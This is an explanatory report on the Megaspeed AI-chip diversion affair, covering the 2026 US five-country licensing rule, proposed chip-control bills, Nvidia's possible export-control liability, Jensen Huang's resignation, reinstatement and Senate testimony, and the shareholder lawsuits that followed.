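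The choice of countries is harder to assess, because BIS described all five as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion" without publishing evidence for each. The reported cases partly support including the four in Southeast Asia. Megaspeed's group operated in or shipped through most of them, and the Thai company OBON reportedly received billions of dollars' worth of servers in the Super Micro case. Nothing made public about Megaspeed explains why Brazil is on the list. Officials may have intelligence about Brazil or expect smugglers to go there next.

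Malaysia's government has pointed to its own controls, which since July 2025 have required permits for high-performance US AI chips that leave the country or pass through it, and its trade ministry is checking whether anyone lawfully reexported the chips that Speedmatrix imported, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Chip Rule Adds Licensing Checks for Five Countries and Data Centers* (2026). Because Malaysia's permits cover chips leaving the country and the new US licenses cover chips entering it, the two governments could make both systems more effective by comparing records. Singapore's ministries said they were discussing the rule's scope with US officials and looking for ways to keep chips available to legitimate businesses.

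The research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or canceled soon after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). It also reports that banks paused related lending and that Nvidia instructed its partners to stop sending AI servers to four countries in Southeast Asia. Some of this business may resume once suppliers get licenses, so the total is not yet a loss. Other SemiAnalysis evidence supports the rule. The firm estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, over 15 times the capacity of Megaspeed's largest lease. If that is even roughly right, diversion extends far beyond one company in Singapore.

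American chipmakers had made similar complaints about the AI Diffusion Rule. In comments to BIS, their trade association, the Semiconductor Industry Association, objected to worldwide licensing and country quotas on mainstream products "regardless of use case or cluster size" (SIA, 2025). The 2026 rule avoids some of these problems by adding five countries instead of licensing the whole world, and by setting a minimum cluster size for the rental control. But the five-country requirement has no such minimum, so a Malaysian hospital that wants a single server with eight H100s now needs a license, just as a large cloud company does.

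Companies in the region may also have to choose between American chips and Chinese customers. Greg Poling of CSIS told the broadcaster CNA that avoiding the choice would become "progressively harder". The rule does not force that choice yet, because a data center can serve Chinese companies below the threshold or apply for a license above it. SemiAnalysis expects Chinese developers to train more of their models at home and run them in foreign data centers, which is compatible with a limit that allows a few hundred chips at a time.

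### The bills in Congress

Members of Congress had proposed tighter chip controls before the affair, and it gave them a new argument. None of the four bills below appears to have become law by early December 2026.

The proposal closest to the case came from Senator Pete Ricketts, who wanted to give Commerce 30 days to decide on a listing. BIS listed Megaspeed on 23 November 2026, before any such deadline applied. If the deadline had run from the inspection of 24 June 2025, Commerce would have had to decide by 24 July, nearly four months before the large GB300 delivery. It could still have decided against a listing, but it would have had to do so openly, which would have made it much harder to leave the matter unresolved for 17 months. Of the four bills, this one would have been the most likely to change the outcome.

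Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to help locate chips after they are sold. As introduced, the bill would give Commerce 180 days to require that advanced chips have a way of verifying their location before they can be exported. Exporters would also have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted or tampered with.

One way to check a chip's location is to measure how long it takes to answer a message from a server in a known place. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometers, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Johor is well inside that range. Shanghai is about 3,800 kilometers away, so a reply from there would take at least 38 milliseconds. A fast reply shows that the chip is nearby, unless someone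 has copied the secret key that identifies it. A slow reply is weak evidence of distance, because network congestion can also cause delays.

Such checks could have settled much of the dispute over the 50,000 chips missing from Nvidia's count. They would not have worked on servers still in boxes, since a chip has to be switched on to respond. They also show where a chip is but not who is using it, so they would have revealed nothing about rentals to Alibaba. The bill also came too late for most of Megaspeed's purchases, which the company had made by mid-May. Even if Congress had passed it on the day Cotton introduced it, Commerce would have had until November 2025 to impose the requirement.

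The AI Overwatch Act would let Congress review and block exports of advanced AI chips to China and other adversaries, much as it can with major arms sales. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the bill in December 2025, and his committee approved it the next month. The bill would probably have made no difference to Megaspeed, because suppliers didn't need licenses to ship to the group in Malaysia, so Congress would have had no applications to review.

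The MATCH Act is about chipmaking machines. Its supporters want to cut China off from more of them, including those from allied countries. Megaspeed bought finished chips, so the bill is not directly relevant to the case.

Any of these four measures could still pass as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense policy bill, which Congress usually finishes in December. Supporters of chip controls often try to attach their proposals to it because members are reluctant to vote against it. But in December 2025 negotiators dropped one such proposal, the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China. It is unclear whether the fiscal year 2027 bill will include any of the four.

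## Nvidia's exposure and Jensen Huang's departure and return

Nvidia is not on the Entity List, and BIS did not accuse it of anything when it listed Megaspeed. But Nvidia designed the chips at the center of the case, and its legal exposure depends mostly on what it knew about Megaspeed while it was still supplying them.

### Eleven days out of office

In early November 2026 The New York Times reported on the affair and US suspicions that Alice Huang had ties to Chinese intelligence. On 8 November Nvidia's independent directors opened an investigation into whether the relationship had broken US law or company policy, and hired outside lawyers to run it, according to Dina (2026), in *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri*.

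The board accepted Huang's resignation on 11 November, according to a securities filing cited in Bot Mutiny's *Nvidia Derivative Suit Names Jensen Huang, Others* (2026), and Nvidia announced it the next day. He also gave up his board seat. Colette Kress, the chief financial officer, became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones became Nvidia's first chairman. Nvidia's shares fell more than 10 percent before the market opened, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in big blow to AI boom* (2026).

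The board did not at first plan to take Huang back. Days before it reinstated him, Jones said that it "does not intend" to do so (Nolan, 2026, *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang*).

President Trump pressed for Huang's return. On Sunday 22 November he posted that it "would be the best thing for the company" (Orton, 2026, *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*). Semafor reported that he also dialed into a board meeting to argue for it (cited in Mollman, *Donald Trump's Role in Jensen Huang's Reinstatement Under Scrutiny*). Huang later told senators that Trump had called him twice while he was out of the job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*).

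Nvidia's board voted unanimously on 23 November to reinstate Huang as president, chief executive and director. Nvidia said it was confident, based on input senior US officials had given the board, that his return posed no national security risk. It did not name the officials or say what they had told the board. Trump wrote that, according to the attorney general, nothing the government had found showed Huang breaking the law. In the same statement, he urged Nvidia to continue its internal investigation of its export control compliance.

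Mollman reports that the shares rose more than 30 percent that day. Investors were reacting to Huang's return, not the Megaspeed listing, which BIS filed at 4:15 p.m., after regular trading had closed.

Trump had a financial interest in Nvidia when he reassured the company. He holds millions of dollars of its stock through investment accounts, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Nvidia also gave US$25 million to his ballroom project a couple of months before his administration allowed H200 sales to China. The White House says outside institutions manage his investments independently and denies any conflict of interest. Trump's assurance was about national security and the evidence so far. It did not establish that Nvidia had followed the export rules, and no report describes the Justice Department promising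 not to bring charges.

### The allegations about Alice Huang

News reports differ on what US officials believe about Alice Huang. NPR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang steps down amid alleged spy scandal* (2026) cited reporting that US intelligence officials had concluded that China's top spy agency recruited her. Three weeks later, NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reported that officials said she had contact with a Chinese spy agency. The second claim is much weaker, since a person can have contact with an intelligence service without working for it. Both claims come from officials' accounts, not published evidence.

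Beijing has dismissed the allegations as baseless. Jensen Huang says he first learned of the suspicions from The New York Times in November. "I don't believe she is a Chinese intelligence asset," he told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. He also said in written testimony that he had never given her sensitive or confidential information. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, replied that spies also influence their targets, according to the transcript in *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (Decoding Fox News, 2026).

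For export controls, it matters less whether she was a spy than whether the relationship affected how Nvidia dealt with Megaspeed. It could have done so in two ways:

- She might have told him something about where Megaspeed's chips were going. BIS warns exporters that an employee's knowledge can count as the company's, so what she told the chief executive could count against Nvidia. There is no public evidence that she told him anything of the kind.
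- Staff might have been reluctant to question a customer with a personal connection to their boss. Huang told senators that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board, so directors had no chance to keep him away from decisions about Megaspeed.

### What would make Nvidia liable

Many violations of the EAR depend on what a company knew. Under the regulations, "knowledge" includes both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if someone consciously disregarded facts or deliberately avoided learning them.

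In a letter of 1 June, Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, applied this standard to Nvidia (Senate Banking Committee, 2026). She quoted BIS guidance that a company that goes ahead despite an unexplained red flag risks "having had 'knowledge'" of a violation. Under the same guidance, deliberately ignoring warning signs can lead to a heavier penalty.

But knowledge is not an offense unless there is also a violation, and until 19 November 2026 most sales of advanced chips to a Malaysian or Singaporean company needed no license. The table lists the main ways supplying Megaspeed could still have been illegal.

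| Possible violation | What officials would have to show | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed supply to a Chinese-owned group | Megaspeed's headquarters or ultimate parent was in China, and Nvidia made, caused or aided the export | Nvidia's compliance team found no Chinese shareholders, but it is unclear who controls Swiftdata |
| Supplying chips bound for China | Nvidia knew, or was aware of a high probability, that they would go there | No documented shipment to China by Megaspeed |
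| Selling or servicing chips after a violation | Someone had exported those particular chips illegally, and Nvidia knew | No established violation |
| Supplying chips to train AI for Chinese weapons or military intelligence | Nvidia knew of the planned use | The New York Times could not establish that a military-linked lab used Megaspeed's chips |

The first route is the easiest to prove against whoever exported the chips, because a civil case over an unlicensed export does not require proof of knowledge. The last route was a narrow exception to BIS's general view that its rules did not cover renting out computing power. BIS warned suppliers about this exception in May 2025.

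### Civil and criminal penalties

The maximum civil fine for each violation, even an unintentional one, is the greater of $300,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. If every sale in Bloomberg's $4.6 billion estimate had been illegal, and Nvidia had been responsible for the full value of the servers, the maximum would be about $9.2 billion, or about a week of Nvidia's current revenue.

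Fines are usually far below the maximum. In 2023 the American disk drive maker Seagate agreed to pay a $300 million fine for about $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei. At the same ratio, the fine for $4.6 billion of sales would be about $1.25 billion.

BIS can also take away a company's right to export, which would do Nvidia far more damage than a fine. When BIS did this to ZTE in 2018, the company's main operations stopped within weeks. Nvidia depends on moving chips and servers between countries, so such an order could halt much of its business. The government would be very reluctant to impose one on the largest supplier of AI chips, and Trump has publicly defended the company's chief executive.

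In a criminal case, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the defendant acted willfully, which generally means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. They would need something like a message in which an Nvidia manager acknowledged that a sale was illegal and approved it anyway. Showing that managers missed obvious warning signs would not be enough. Convicted individuals face up to 20 years in prison, and each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

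### Selling through server makers

Nvidia sells most of its data center chips through other companies, so the exporter of a finished server is usually the server's manufacturer, which has the main duty to find out who the buyer is. Huang told senators that chips were being diverted after Nvidia sold them. Asked about companies that rent out computing power, he said their users were "not my customers", which made it hard to know who they were.

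The EAR prohibit causing or aiding someone else's violation, and selling an item that the seller knows someone is about to export illegally. If Nvidia had sold chips to a server maker knowing that the servers were for an illegal shipment, it could be liable even if it never dealt with the final buyer. In practice, that knowledge is harder to prove when a server maker is in between.

Jensen Huang's explanation is more convincing for an obscure buyer such as OBON, the Thai company in the Super Micro case, than for Megaspeed. Megaspeed advertised itself as an Nvidia Cloud Partner, and The Information reported that Nvidia's sales team had introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang in 2022. Nvidia's compliance staff had looked into Megaspeed's ownership, and Nvidia employees had visited the data centers. The partnership gave Nvidia more opportunities to notice a problem, though it does not make Nvidia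 responsible for what Megaspeed did with its chips.

Warren also questioned Nvidia's oversight of the server makers. She pointed out that Nvidia still listed Super Micro as a partner more than two months after prosecutors charged one of its co-founders with smuggling.

### What Nvidia knew before June 2025

Huang testified that he learned in 2024 of a US investigation into whether Megaspeed was diverting chips, according to NPR. The Straits Times reports that he first became aware in 2025 that Megaspeed might be diverting them. He may have meant that he heard of the government's suspicions in 2024 and came to share them in 2025. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, so if NPR's account is right, Huang already knew during those weeks that the government was investigating the company.

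During a site visit, Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's staff inspect some servers that were still in their boxes. Huang said this first made Nvidia suspicious and led Tim Teter, its general counsel, to stop shipments. The reports do not give the date of the visit. If it took place in May or June 2025, Nvidia acted within weeks, but if it took place before that spring, Nvidia kept supplying a customer that had refused an inspection.

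Given a refusal like this, the government's investigation and the size of the orders, Nvidia should have held further shipments until it got an explanation.

Nvidia has reasonable answers. Megaspeed had leased large amounts of data center space and had Alibaba as a customer, which could explain the orders. Nvidia says it asked the government in 2025 whether it had to cut Megaspeed off and was told no. BIS also had inspectors and legal powers that Nvidia lacked, and it did not list Megaspeed until November 2026. But the government's failure to act does not authorize exports, and it would not excuse a company that knew about a particular illegal shipment.

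Huang told senators he believed that Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them. This statement is narrower than the legal test in two ways. Under the EAR, a company can have knowledge of diversion without believing it is happening, if it is aware of a high probability that it is. Megaspeed's group also bought many of its servers from Aivres and other manufacturers, so it was often not Nvidia's direct customer.

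On the public evidence, Nvidia had strong grounds for suspicion by mid-2025 at the latest. A civil case would still need proof of an underlying violation, which nobody has published, and a criminal case would also need proof of intent.

### Supply after the "no sell" listing

In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, the company's own record of customers it refuses to supply. The list has no legal force. The decision helps Nvidia's defense because it shows the company responding to red flags, but it also makes any later supply harder to defend because Nvidia already considered Megaspeed too risky to sell to.

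Indirect sales very probably continued, since the GB300 chips the group imported in November 2025 closely match an order Speedmatrix placed in July. A server maker was therefore willing to accept and deliver the order despite Nvidia's decision.

Nvidia may have listed Megaspeed without its subsidiaries. Huang told senators that the company was learning about Megaspeed's "affiliates" from the news, "just as you are". If Nvidia and its partners were checking orders only against Megaspeed's own name, that could explain how Speedmatrix bought the machines. But The New York Times had described Speedmatrix's purchases in October 2025, the month before the delivery, so by then Nvidia could have told its partners to treat Speedmatrix's orders as Megaspeed's.

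Alternatively, the server maker may already have owned the chips, and Nvidia may have had no contractual right to stop the resale. Nvidia's records should show which chips went into the November shipment, when it sold them and whether anyone asked who would receive them. Even if Nvidia knew the destination, the delivery was legal unless Megaspeed was Chinese-owned or the chips were bound for China.

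### What Megaspeed was worth to Nvidia

Megaspeed was a very large customer by Southeast Asian standards but accounted for a small share of Nvidia's revenue. The table compares estimates of Megaspeed's purchases with Nvidia's total revenue in the quarters when the purchases arrived.

| Purchases | Estimated value | Nvidia's revenue | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speedmatrix, June 2024 to June 2025 (The New York Times) | Almost $2 billion | About $195 billion in five quarters | 1.0% |
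| Megaspeed's group, June 2024 to October 2025 (Bloomberg) | About $3.8 billion | About $252 billion in six quarters | 1.5% |
| Megaspeed's group, November 2025 (Bloomberg) | $787 million | $68.1 billion in one quarter | 1.2% |

These percentages overstate Nvidia's income from Megaspeed because the customs values are for complete servers, and part of that money went to the server manufacturers and their other suppliers.

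Megaspeed's share of Nvidia's revenue was higher at the peak of its buying. If Megaspeed made more than half of its $3.8 billion of purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, it bought at least $1.9 billion worth in that period. Those weeks fell in two quarters in which Nvidia's revenue totaled about $91 billion, so Megaspeed would have accounted for at least 2 percent of that revenue. American companies generally have to disclose customers that provide 10 percent or more of revenue, and Megaspeed was never close to that.

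Nvidia has also grown since then. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, including $107.6 billion from data centers. At that rate, it takes in $4.6 billion in less than four days.

The listing itself therefore costs Nvidia very little. If the "no sell" list worked, Nvidia had no sales to Megaspeed to lose. If the group had kept buying through server makers at the pace of its November 2025 delivery, roughly $800 million a quarter, Nvidia would lose about 0.7 percent of its revenue. Most of the data center space and customers would also remain, and other companies could buy chips to serve them.

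Nvidia has more to lose if other customers turn out to be like Megaspeed. The short-seller Culper Research alleged in May 2026 that China still accounted for more than 20 percent of Nvidia's computing revenue in its 2026 fiscal year, partly through smuggling and Southeast Asian intermediaries, which would be tens of billions of dollars. That figure includes legal sales, but tighter controls on all intermediaries would still affect Nvidia far more than losing Megaspeed.

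### What Nvidia has told investors

Nvidia's latest full quarterly report covers the three months to 26 July 2026, before Huang's resignation, the listing and the new five-country license requirement. Nvidia missed the 4 December deadline for its next report and filed a notice giving its reasons. It aims to submit the report by 9 December, when a five-day extension ends.

In the notice, Nvidia disclosed material weaknesses in its financial controls, meaning flaws serious enough that a significant accounting error could go undetected. It blamed senior management, which had "failed to set an appropriate tone at the top". Managers had not reported relationships as the conflict-of-interest policy required, and staff had not passed on complaints made to an internal hotline (Second Order by TKN, *Nvidia misses its 10-Q date and re-checks controlled chip shipments in Taiwan*, 2026). Investors can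 no longer rely on Nvidia's earlier assurances about these controls, or on its auditor's opinion of them in the annual report for the year to 25 January 2026. Nvidia said the weaknesses had not caused any misstatement in past accounts.

The directors' investigation now covers possible breaches of export controls. According to Dina, it also covers a relationship between Ajay Puri, Nvidia's former head of worldwide sales, and a former sales leader at Super Micro. The relationship could matter to the export case because Super Micro is a major buyer of Nvidia's chips and its co-founder faces smuggling charges. Nvidia has not announced that it found an export violation.

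Nvidia is separately rechecking whether certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan complied with US rules, and it warned of possible fines. Nothing reported about the notice connects these shipments to Megaspeed. The review could still matter because manufacturers in Taiwan assemble many of the servers that contain Nvidia's chips. Customers headquartered there accounted for $30.3 billion of the latest quarter's revenue, about eight times the estimated $3.8 billion of hardware that Megaspeed had bought by October 2025.

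Nvidia disclosed that it shipped $2.4 billion of Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H200, to China in the latest quarter. Its forecast for the next quarter assumes no data center chip revenue from China, according to IANS's *US securities regulator probing Nvidia's investor disclosures* (2026).

### The Senate hearing of 3 December

Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee for about three hours, two days after House members had questioned him in private for more than 11 hours. He apologized to the senators for falling short of Nvidia's standards of conduct. He also changed his position on smuggling, saying he now believed that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it".

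Huang had told Bloomberg in May 2025, and again that November, that there was no evidence of diversion. He made the first statement in the same month that Commerce asked Nvidia for its Megaspeed records, and the second five months after Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed. He gave investors and lawmakers a more reassuring picture than Nvidia's own decisions suggested, though he could argue that suspicion is not evidence and that stopping sales was a precaution.

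Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. He said the company had created new positions to oversee compliance and national security, and developed a system called Fleet Intelligence to help verify the identity and location of chips. He acknowledged that some customers and countries might not accept the system. A voluntary system would be least useful with a customer that has something to hide, such as one that refuses to let inspectors open its boxes.

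Senators of both parties were unconvinced. Pete Ricketts, a Republican, told Huang, "I don't believe a single word that you say," and called for subpoenas of Nvidia's directors. Catherine Cortez Masto, a Democrat, said she could not tell whether his answers reflected "willful blindness or just plain incompetence." The distinction matters legally because willful blindness can count as knowledge under the EAR, while incompetence generally does not.

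On the day of the hearing, a Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia. The statement is significant because the department leads the criminal investigation of Megaspeed and can obtain records that reporters cannot, but that investigation is unfinished. Nvidia revealed the next day that it was rechecking its Taiwan shipments, so it had not yet established whether it had complied.

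### Lawsuits and other open inquiries

Investors began suing before Huang resigned. A shareholder filed the first proposed class action on 9 November, claiming that Nvidia had misled investors about national security concerns and risks to its reputation, according to Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Over CEO's Fling With Suspected Spy*. The proposed class covers people who bought Nvidia's securities between 19 December 2024 and 12 November 2026, and investors have until 8 January 2027 to ask to lead the case, according to Levine's *Nvidia Securities Class Action (NVDA)* (2026).

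Another shareholder, Steve Schnipper, sued Huang, Kress and current and former directors in federal court in California on 18 November. He brought a derivative suit, meaning he sued on Nvidia's behalf, so any damages would go to the company rather than to him. He alleges that Nvidia's public filings and proxy statements, which shareholders receive before voting, were false or misleading about Megaspeed. Law360's *Nvidia Investor Sues Board Over Ex-CEO's Alleged Spy Affair* describes an investor's claim that Nvidia's directors and executives made $2 billion from insider trades while ignoring red flags. No court has upheld any of these allegations.

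The investors would need to show that Nvidia made misleading statements that mattered to its shareholders, but they could win without proving that any chip reached China illegally. Huang's past denials of diversion may therefore be more dangerous in these cases than in an export case. The Wall Street Journal reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what companies tell investors, is also investigating whether Nvidia's disclosures were misleading. The commission does not comment on whether investigations exist.

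Congress set a 25 November deadline for answers to some of its written questions about the affair, and has since widened its inquiries. The Senate Banking Committee has authorized a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December. *'Troubling and potentially telling'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that a Republican senator has also demanded Commerce's letters to Nvidia about Megaspeed. Those letters could be the most useful evidence yet of what Nvidia knew. A specific written warning before the purchases of spring 2025 would make it very hard for Nvidia to deny having seen a red flag, while a routine request for records would support Huang's account.
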